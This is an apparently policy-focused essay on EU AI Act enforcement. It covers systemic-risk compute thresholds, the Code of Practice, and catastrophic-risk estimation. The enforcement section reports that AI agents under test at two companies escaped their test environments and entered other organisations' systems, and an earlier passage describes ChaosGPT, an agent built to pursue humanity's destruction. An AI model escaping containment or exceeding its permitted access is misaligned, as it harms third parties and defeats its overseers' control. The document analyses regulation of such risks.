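Authorities will also have to rank firms. The AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which requires authorities to choose their checks by risk. They must consider the product's hazards, the firm's activities and past record, and complaints and other reports, including those in the media. Like the food law, the regulation doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get. One country's inspectors may begin with a CV program that 500 employers use, while another country's may begin with a small rival that has attracted complaints. If the AI Act follows the pattern of food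 inspection, the same program could be a priority in one member state and go unexamined in another.

AI regulators will probably neglect low-ranked firms more than food safety inspectors did. An English food inspector who never visits a café at least knows that it exists, but an AI authority can't draw a random sample of minimal-risk systems because most are in no database. It could sample the registered opt-outs instead. Checking 20 of these a year would take little work and would help the authority learn whether firms are misusing that route.

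The Act also divides responsibility. If the CV program runs on another company's language model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the program. Each could assume that the other is dealing with the bias, much as the FSA counted on the Bank of England. The division makes sense because few national authorities could examine a large model alone, but it works only if the two regulators share their findings.

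### Two readings of the postponement

In 2026 the legislators postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply. One can read this as protecting the institutions. If the duties had applied on time, the first news report of an AI system unfairly rejecting an applicant could have revealed that an authority had no staff and that the Commission had no technical standards in place. After the postponement, the same rejection breaches no high-risk duty, so nobody has failed to enforce one, although the applicant is no better off.

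It can also be read as ordinary prudence. Without standards, a small firm would have had to guess what the Act required, and authorities in different countries would have guessed differently. Large companies can afford a wrong guess more easily than small ones. If few firms know how to meet a duty, firms may also get used to ignoring the law, which would harm applicants in the longer run.

Some of the evidence suggests prudence rather than self-protection. The Commission's original proposal would have started the high-risk rules once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the present dates as a final limit. The legislators removed that condition and kept the dates. An institution trying to protect itself would be unlikely to choose a public deadline over the power to decide when it was ready. The AI Office also took on more responsibility in the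 same law, which does not fit well with avoiding blame, although organisations often want to grow.

Other evidence suggests self-protection, or at least haste. A bank needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software will help decide on their applications, yet this duty is also delayed until December 2027. If legislators had been worried only about standards, they could have let it begin on time. They may have thought it simpler to move all the duties together.

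Letters from 2025 between national authorities and their ministries might show whether officials worried more about confused firms or about their own exposure, which would help separate the two readings. Researchers could also compare countries. Governments whose authorities were ready had less to fear from the original date, so if self-protection was the motive, they should have been less eager for a delay. If they wanted it just as much, prudence is the better explanation.

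How the authorities use the extra time also bears on whether the delay was prudent. New inspectors and shared test data would support that reading, while another postponement with the same few staff would count heavily against it. Member states have to report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff every two years, and the next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for Annex III apply.

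Once inspections begin, researchers could compare the complaints authorities receive with the firms they visit. Press coverage is a legitimate reason to inspect a firm, so a visit after a newspaper story shows little about inspectors' motives. Serious, well-documented complaints that no journalist has written about will reveal more. If inspectors regularly set these aside for minor matters that have reached the news, they are probably managing the risk to themselves.

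## Systemic risk: the category for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term came from banking, where economists use it for dangers in which one failure sets off others. The British government, for example, guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits partly to stop the panic from spreading to other banks. The term's meaning changed when it was applied to AI.

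### From bank runs to language models

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, and the evidence for it is that most of the parts move together. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal article on the AI Act's use of the term, takes this definition from a 2003 article by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott. Suppose a bank has to sell its mortgages quickly. Mortgage prices fall, other banks that own similar mortgages look weaker, and their customers start withdrawing money, even though some of these banks might have been sound the week before.

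In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied the term "systemic risk" to health, transport, telecommunications and the environment. It pointed out in its report that close connections help people respond to a danger but also help the danger spread. Carey gives the example of aviation, which lets countries send help quickly after a disaster but which also spread Covid-19.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 moved the term "systemic risk" further from finance. It applies the term to effects that very large platforms and search engines must assess, but instead of defining it, the Act gives examples such as illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. These harms can occur even when a service works as its engineers intended, as when a video service shows dieting videos to millions of unhappy teenagers.

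Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

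| | What makes a risk systemic | How the law selects companies |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | One institution's failure spreads to others | Mainly by their size and their links to other institutions |
| Digital Services Act | A service affects a very large number of people | By users, at least 45 million a month in the EU |
| AI Act | Advanced capabilities cause harm that can spread through other products | By the model's capabilities, which the Act presumes from the computation used in training |

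The AI Act's definition of systemic risk again includes spreading, but it adds the condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which can exclude risks that a bank supervisor would call systemic. If forty companies build CV-ranking programs on the same language model, and an update makes the model mark down anyone who has taken time off to care for a child, all forty programs change on the same day. But a much weaker model could have the same bias, so the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice treats a model that helps one person build a biological weapon as a central case of systemic risk, although no failure passes from one company to another.

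Carey makes a related comparison with financial systemic risk, which arises inside the financial system and has past examples, such as the 2008 crisis, that economists can study. The risks of general-purpose models arise largely from how people and institutions use them. One taxonomy Carey cites lists thirteen categories of risk and fifty sources. Carey called these risks speculative in 2025. They have been less so since the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at two companies broke into other organisations' systems.

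### How a model enters the class

The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the class. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used a total of more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

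The Commission can also designate a model if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, amount of computation, inputs and outputs, test results, autonomy and number of users. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey points out that the Annex does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

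A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. When it does so, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used $10^{25}$ operations to train a weak model might submit test results showing that the model is far behind the leading ones. The Commission then decides, which makes this stricter than the opt-out for high-risk systems, where the provider's own judgement takes effect unless an authority challenges it.

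Once a model is in the class, its provider must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

### Working out the computation

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the operations used in training:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

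$N$ is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. $D$ is the number of tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | $9 \times 10^{22}$ | Just below the guideline for general-purpose models |
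| 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Below the systemic-risk line |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Above the systemic-risk line |

The first row gives the Commission's guideline of $10^{23}$ operations, which indicates which models count as general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary. The model should also be able to do a wide range of tasks and either generate language or turn text into images or video. Models below the figure can still qualify if they are general enough.

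A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the systemic-risk threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion tokens to cross it.

The model could also cross the threshold through later work, because the Act counts all the computation that goes into improving a model, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If the developer used another $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations on these, the total would be $1.03 \times 10^{25}$, and the model would be in the class. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold.

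The Act sets the threshold as a total number of operations used in training, so even a slow computer can train a model that exceeds the threshold if it runs for long enough. Carey sometimes describes the threshold as a number of operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.

### Where the line stands in late 2026

The threshold covered every frontier model at the time, according to AI Frontiers' July 2025 commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Carey counts about 25 models above it in 2025, all from private companies, and reports that 63 models had reached $10^{24}$ by December 2024.

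The number of models above the threshold must be larger now. Epoch AI, the research group behind Carey's count, estimated in 2024 that the computation used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A developer at $10^{24}$ whose models grew at that pace would reach $10^{25}$ in about eighteen months. Many of the developers behind those 63 models probably could not afford such growth, so some may not have crossed the threshold. An exact count depends on the list of models in the class, which the Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date.

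The threshold is still $10^{25}$ in the official text that incorporates the Digital Omnibus, although the Omnibus changed much of the high-risk class. The legislators called it an "initial threshold" in the Act's preamble and said it should change with technology. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament and the Council can block.

It is not obvious whether the computation threshold should rise or fall. If the class is for the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the Commission should keep raising the threshold so that the class doesn't include models that are no longer exceptional. But if the class is for dangerous models, the threshold should probably fall. A model that can help someone attack a power grid remains dangerous after a better model is released, and better algorithms produce the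 same abilities with less computation.

The model may become less harmful, however, if the grid's operators use the time to repair their systems. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that membership of the class may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation". Such adaptation is a sensible reason to let a model out of the class, but the amount of computation used to train the model does not show whether society has adapted.

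### Is the threshold an empty formula?

Carey's main objection is that the AI Act turned uncertainty about AI into a legal category instead of resolving it. A provider whose model exceeds $10^{25}$ operations learns nothing from that about what might go wrong. The definition of high-impact capabilities is little more help, because it compares a model with other models and doesn't refer to any particular danger. Carey borrows Luhmann's criticism of legal formulas that leave every decision open and "merely give the impression that something is happening".

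In another of Carey's examples, the EU regulated the mesh of fishing nets to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the policy, because taking the largest fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. The EU had to adopt some scientific view in order to legislate, and it then enforced that view after the experts had changed their minds. Carey expects the same difficulty with general-purpose models, where much less of the science is settled.

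The threshold can be defended as a way to decide only which models to examine more closely. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, made this case for training computation in 2024. The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, but it tends to rise with the model's abilities, outsiders can check it, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. Tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, take experts weeks and need a finished model.

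This defence answers much of Carey's objection. A provider whose model meets the threshold must investigate it, and that investigation is supposed to find the danger. Carey also overstates the case by claiming that the threshold rests on the assumption that smaller models pose no systemic risk. The Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk too.

But the Commission has to notice these models first, and providers below the threshold do not have to notify anyone. It therefore faces the same problem as inspectors who never visit low-ranked firms. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers and cheaply obtain much of its ability. Carey adds that they can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which does not add to its training compute. As these methods improve, more of the models that matter will fall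 below the threshold.

The legislators also wrote in the preamble that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Training computation may once have come close to being a strong predictor of capabilities, but it was never one of risk, which also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has.

Carey regards the resulting uncertainty as a defect in the law. O'Malley's work on governing without numerical estimates suggests it may be partly how the law governs. The legislators did not know what the most advanced models would be able to do, so they required the companies that build them to find out. The governmentality reading fits this arrangement better than it fits Annex III, where legislators themselves decided which uses were dangerous.

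### Models and the products built on them

A model cannot do anything until someone puts it into a system, with an interface and often with access to other software. Carey therefore calls the Act's distinction between models and systems artificial. The provider of a model with systemic risk has extensive duties, while a company that builds a product on the model has mostly transparency duties, unless the product is high-risk.

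Suppose a start-up connects a leading model to its customers' email and bank accounts and sells it as a personal assistant. The model's maker must assess systemic risks. The start-up must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, but it does not have to assess systemic risks, even though it gave the model access to their accounts. Carey fears that companies will exploit this gap by putting powerful models into products that count as minimal-risk.

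The gap has narrowed somewhat since Carey wrote. Under the final Code of Practice, a model's maker should consider the software that others may foreseeably combine with the model. Assistants with access to bank accounts are easy to foresee. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office supervise both the model and the product when the same company makes them. The start-up's product is the harder case, because the start-up may have connected the model to something the model's maker never thought of.

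Carey offers no simple remedy. Duties on everyone who builds on a model would burden small companies and scatter responsibility for the risk among hundreds of them. Model makers could instead set conditions in their contracts, such as requiring a person to approve every payment. This would put the duty on the company that understands the model best, but also make a few large companies the regulators of their own customers.

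### The Code of Practice

The Act says little about how to assess a systemic risk. The details are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the part that applies to the most advanced models. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and seven other independent experts to lead the drafting. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part, and Carey counts over a thousand participants.

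Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with the Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways.

Providers that sign the Code know what the AI Office expects, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, and the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

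Each signatory writes a framework describing how it will keep systemic risks acceptable, and applies it to every model in the class. For a company that is about to release a new model, and is worried about cyberattacks, the process might go like this:

1. It identifies the risk and writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to attack a hospital's network.
2. It analyses the risk. It studies past incidents and forecasts, tests the model's hacking skills, works out how an attack would unfold, and estimates the risk.
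3. It compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set beforehand.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards, such as blocking suspicious users or guarding the model against theft, and starts again at step 1.

The company must finish this process before it puts the model on the market. During development it also runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the computation used in training doubles. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

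### Who decides what is acceptable

In step 3, the company applies its own criteria. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, summarizes these as clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk. Companies normally express them as tiers of capability. For cyberattacks, a tier 1 model might help an amateur use known tools, a tier 2 model might help an expert find new flaws, and a tier 3 model might find and exploit them alone. One company could accept tier 2 as long as it monitors users, another could refuse to release such a model at all, and both would comply if they gave good enough reasons.

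CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies have to define the tiers in advance, so they cannot relax them to suit a release decision. This constrains companies only partly, because a company may update its framework if it logs what changed and why. The Code requires a confirmed framework two weeks before a release, but it doesn't obviously stop a company from loosening a tier a month before one. The AI Office would receive the new version within five working days and could object, but the public might not find out why the tier changed.

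The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. A company that tells the AI Office it expects a tier 3 model next spring has a reason to prepare the tier 3 safeguards by then, even though the date is its own estimate and no official has ordered it to prepare them. This is about as close as the AI Act comes to what Rose and Miller call government at a distance.

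The AI Office could check whether the forecasts have this effect. They probably don't if models regularly reach a tier earlier than the company forecast, or if the company puts safeguards in place only after a model reaches the tier.

Carey objects that the companies which create the risk also define it. They have the expertise, but they can use it to consider only the risks they know how to measure. Carey also cites research on online gambling, where the industry's codes of conduct helped it establish its own idea of responsible behaviour.

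The order of events gives this objection some support. Anthropic and OpenAI published versions of their safety frameworks in 2023, and issued the versions in the Future of Life Institute's comparison in the spring of 2025, before the Code was final. The Code's tiers and safeguards resemble what these companies were already doing. The companies may have shaped the rules to suit themselves, or the drafters may have copied the only working examples available. Either way, the important change came from the AI Act itself, which legally requires providers to manage systemic risks whether or not they have signed the Code. Before, a company could abandon its voluntary framework without answering to anyone.

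### Four risks ahead of fundamental rights

Companies identify systemic risks by two routes. Every signatory must assess the four risks on a fixed list:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- Large-scale cyberattacks
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

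For all other risks, the company draws up its own list, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses each risk and decides whether it is systemic. A company must therefore consider whether its model could discriminate on a large scale, but it may conclude that this is not a systemic risk and go no further, which it cannot do for cyberattacks.

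Carey criticised this ranking as it appeared in the third draft of the Code, which put fundamental rights among "other types of risk for potential consideration". The final version is somewhat stricter because it requires companies to draw up the second list, but the four fixed risks still come first.

Carey attributes this to companies' preference for risks they can model technically. That cannot fully explain it, since loss of control and manipulation are also hard to measure. The Act's wording may matter as much. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination is not, because very simple software can discriminate. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, so the legislators must have expected some harms to rights to qualify. Mass surveillance might qualify if an advanced model could read and summarise a whole population's messages.

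Another possible defence of the ranking is that other parts of the Act protect rights. For example, the high-risk class covers discrimination in hiring. But its rules do not apply yet, and they leave out uses such as selecting tenants.

The ranking already affects the forms that companies can use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for the framework, with a heading for each of the four fixed risks under "known unacceptable risks" and a general part on how to discover others. The template lists cyberattacks, but a company filling it in has to think of discrimination on its own. If the governmentality reading is right, companies will write much more about the four risks than about rights. Their published summaries should show whether they do.

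### Is the Code technosolutionist?

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) extend the criticism from the ranking to the whole approach. Technosolutionism means treating social problems as technical ones that experts can fix. The paper compares the AI Act and the Code with the 2019 ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group, looking at eight features of each text, including who is responsible, which risks it names and whether it presents AI as a problem or a solution.

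Oleart and Flores Moleón find that the expert group's guidelines left more room for public debate than the Code does. The group warned that no ethics code could replace ethical reasoning, and its concerns included social and environmental well-being. In the Code, trust comes from documents, such as test results, lists of changes and the report a company must write about each model. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that companies have become joint authors of the rules that bind them. They call the official phrase "human-centric AI" political bullshit because it hides the conflict between the companies and everyone else.

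Part of the contrast comes from the kinds of text they compared. Ethics guidelines normally discuss values and compliance manuals list procedures, so the difference does not prove that the EU changed its mind between 2019 and 2025. They also object that the Act never names the big technology companies, but laws rarely name the companies they regulate. Their claim that the Act ignores the resources and labor behind AI goes too far, since model makers generally have to document energy consumption. The criticism is fairer when it is aimed at the Code's safety chapter or concerns the people who label data.

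Oleart and Flores Moleón see the Omnibus as accelerating the same policy. They describe it as still awaiting adoption, although it had entered into force a few weeks before their article appeared. The final version only partly fits their account, because it lightened several duties but also gave the AI Office more power over the largest companies' products.

The Code supports their view better than some of the evidence they cite. A company's framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, can influence its decision to go ahead with a model, which apparently allows the company to answer that they cannot. The signatories also recognise the importance of involving civil society, but this is in the chapter's introduction and commits them to very little. A company can therefore make a decision that could affect millions of people on its own, provided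 it explains how it decided.

### The first enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models and order companies to withdraw them from the market. It can fine large providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

The first cases concern events in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. Both companies disclosed the events and voluntarily gave the Commission documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of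 the most advanced models. The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Formal investigations could follow in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

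The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code supports the Commission, because both companies signed it and it covers a model's whole life, including development. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The outcome may depend on whether the models were already on sale. OpenAI's lawyers are also likely to point out that its incident took place before the Commission could impose fines.

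The cases also bear on Carey's gap between models and systems, because the agents that got out were models connected to tools that let them act. If the Commission treats agents' behaviour as a risk of the model, the duties on model makers will leave a smaller gap than Carey feared, at least when the same company builds both the model and the agent.

The Commission could rule against either company without deciding how much systemic risk is too much. It could find that the company had skipped a step in its own framework, such as reassessing a model after it became better at hacking. That finding would be easier to defend in court than a ruling that the risk was unacceptable, and it would leave the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

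## Catastrophic risk: whether the classes can handle rare and extreme harms

A law that ranks AI systems by the probability and severity of harm requires some idea of both. An authority that suspects hiring software of bias can count the people the software rejects. But as far as anyone knows, terrorists have never started an epidemic with an AI system's help, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability. Officials still have to decide how much attention such an epidemic deserves compared with harms that happen every day.

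### Low probability, unknown probability and unbounded loss

"Catastrophic risk" covers three difficulties that do not always occur together.

One is low probability, which people can sometimes know exactly. For example, anyone can work out from the number of balls that a EuroMillions ticket has about a one in 140 million chance of winning the jackpot.

A harm can also have an unknown probability, which is not necessarily low. Nobody can say how likely a newly released AI agent is to delete some customer's files within a year, but few programmers would be surprised if it did.

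The last is unbounded loss. Suppose a gambler tosses a coin until it lands tails, and owes €1 if that takes one toss, €2 if it takes two, €4 if it takes three, and so on. The gambler can calculate the exact probability of each possible debt, but no amount of money is certain to cover what he ends up owing.

An insurer can charge a small premium when the probability of a loss is known and low, and it can cap its payout when the loss has no upper limit, but it cannot set a premium when the probability is unknown. The probability of an AI-assisted epidemic is unknown, and the potential loss is close to unbounded, limited only by the size of the human population.

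### The argument against ranking catastrophes

A critic of risk classes can argue as follows:

1. To rank AI by risk, somebody has to estimate how likely each harm is.
2. The most extreme harms from AI have left no record on which to base an estimate.
3. When a loss is very large, a small error in its probability can move it from the bottom of the ranking to the top.
4. So the ranking is least reliable for the harms that would do the most damage.

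Julia Black distinguishes risks, which people can quantify, from known unknowns, which they can describe but not quantify, and unknown unknowns, which nobody has thought of. Fry draws on this distinction and counts some AI harms as unknown unknowns. Fry thinks it makes little sense to call these harms risks, because the word implies that somebody can estimate and control them. Fry's example is ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer set up a month after GPT-4's release with the aim of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, recruited other AI systems and posted on Twitter.

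ChaosGPT is better described as a known unknown, because people had imagined such an agent long before somebody built one. Legislators can list known unknowns such as biological weapons or loss of control, as the EU's Code of Practice does, without assigning a probability to either. For harms that nobody has imagined, they can only require general precautions, such as incident reports and a way to switch a system off. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), the central limitation of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they have not thought of.

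The claim that ranking risks requires estimates is only partly true of the AI Act. Legislators put recruitment in Annex III by judgement, and a model enters the systemic-risk class mainly because of the amount of computation used to train it. The claim applies more strongly inside that class, where companies have to estimate the risks of their own models.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose a disaster would cost €100 billion, and experts put its yearly probability between one in a million and one in 100. A regulator has to rank it against a routine harm that costs €10 million a year.

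| Yearly probability | Expected yearly cost | Rank against the routine harm | Chance of ten years without the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €100,000 | Lower | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100,000 | €1 million | Lower | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | €10 million | Equal | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | €100 million | Higher | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | €1 billion | Higher | 90.4% |

The highest and lowest probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but the expected costs differ by a factor of 10,000. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help the regulator choose between them, because that is the likely outcome in every row. If the regulator had thought the highest and lowest figures equally plausible, it should lower the chance that the highest is right only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. Ruling out one in 100 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster, and ruling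 out one in 10,000, where the ranking changes, would take about 30,000.

A Bayesian would reply that the regulator can still rank the disaster by averaging over its own uncertainty. If it gives the highest figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and the lowest a 99 per cent chance, the expected cost is about €10.1 million, and the disaster ranks just above the routine harm. If it lowers the 1 per cent to 0.9, the expected cost falls to about €9.1 million, and the disaster ranks below the routine harm. The method always produces a ranking, but here a change of a tenth of a percentage point in a subjective probability reverses it.

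But the regulator may not need a full ranking. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster. If it costs €100,000 a year, it is worth having if the yearly probability of the disaster is above one in 500,000, which covers nearly the whole range. If it costs €100 million a year, the probability has to be above one in 500. A regulator who is uncertain about catastrophe therefore has little reason to leave out cheap duties, but will struggle to justify expensive ones.

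### How far apart the experts are

The gap in this example is invented, but real gaps are also large. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents estimated how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

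The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter said 1 per cent or more. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, estimates of 0.005 and 1 per cent would mean five and 1,000 expected deaths a year respectively. A hazard that reliably killed 100 people a year would rank above the outbreak on the lower estimate and below it on the higher one.

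Evidence can bring forecasters' estimates closer together. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6 per cent completed the three main tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models. The median forecaster had expected 12 per cent without AI models and 27 per cent with them. After seeing these results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell to 0.2 per cent, and their answers were much closer together.

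Some of that agreement may be conformity, since the forecasters also saw one another's forecasts. The trial's percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from the summer of 2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are much more capable.

Experts have also been wrong in the opposite direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

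### Heavy tails

Disasters also vary in size. Suppose a €1 billion loss has a 1 per cent chance each year, and each tenfold increase in size makes a loss rarer by a fixed factor. The table shows what each size adds to the expected yearly loss if that factor is 100, 10 or 5.

| Size of loss | 100 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €10 million | €10 million | €10 million |
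| €10 billion | €1 million | €10 million | €20 million |
| €100 billion | €0.1 million | €10 million | €40 million |
| €1,000 billion | €0.01 million | €10 million | €80 million |
| Total | €11.1 million | €40 million | €150 million |

If larger losses are 100 times rarer, officials can ignore everything above €10 billion and miss about 1 per cent of the total. If they are only five times rarer, the largest loss makes up more than half of the total, and adding a loss of €10,000 billion would more than double the total.

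The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the worst cases can dominate a risk calculation when people know little about a system. Experience shows how the system usually behaves but leaves the spread of possible outcomes uncertain, and accounting for that uncertainty raises the calculated probability of extreme outcomes. This produces a fat tail, where the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. From 22 climate studies, Weitzman derived a rough 5 per cent chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

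Weitzman then assumes that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people become poorer. Under that assumption, the expected harm can become infinite, and the usual cost-benefit analysis no longer works. An analyst can make it work again by putting a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, but the result depends heavily on that value.

Another economist, Nordhaus (2010), replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that this result requires either a very fat tail or a very strong aversion to risk. All three columns in the table have fat tails by Weitzman's definition, but the total in the first column barely grows as the losses get larger. Nordhaus also objects that an infinite value leads to absurd choices. For example, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth.

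Another of Nordhaus's objections, more useful to a regulator, is that Weitzman's result concerns the size of the danger, while policy should depend on what people can do about it. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy. Nordhaus suggests a test based on building codes. Planners first work out how far from a fault line to build if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year. They then lower the cutoff to 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent and see whether the distance keeps changing.

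An AI company could do the same with its security. If planning for a once-in-a-millennium theft of its model leads to the same safeguards as planning for a once-in-a-century theft, the company does not need to know much about the rarest and most extreme thefts. It does need to know about them if each step up in rarity requires new safeguards.

The philosopher Dethier thinks that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. The evidence on AI is even weaker. Nordhaus could use the climate of the distant past to put an upper limit on warming, but there is no such record for what future AI systems can do.

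### Severity and capability as substitutes for probability

Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by ranking harms by severity first, as Gasiola and colleagues describe in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A rare epidemic would then stay on the list even if its estimated probability were very small.

Regulators can't classify AI systems by severity alone, because one can imagine a disaster for almost any technology. A spam filter could block a warning to evacuate a town, and thousands of people could die. If only severity counted, spam filters would need the same treatment as models that help design viruses. Regulators therefore have to ask whether a disaster is plausible. This is a question about probability, but it is much easier than deciding whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

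For the most advanced models, the AI Act and developers rely mostly on capability thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these thresholds show that a harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who would attempt an attack and how well defended the targets are.

In research on viruses, for example, AI had reached a capability by April 2025 that experts associated with a fivefold increase in risk. But in the trial that began a few months later, AI gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. A law that tied duties to the written test would have applied them before anyone could show that the danger had grown. That may still have been right, since the duties need to be in place before a later model does give novices such help.

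### Public limits on risk

A government could set a numerical limit, as regulators already do for critical aircraft functions. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI developers rarely publish figures for the greatest risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because readers have to infer the tolerance from the company's capability thresholds. It recommends stating the limit as a probability and an amount of harm, measured in lives lost or economic damage.

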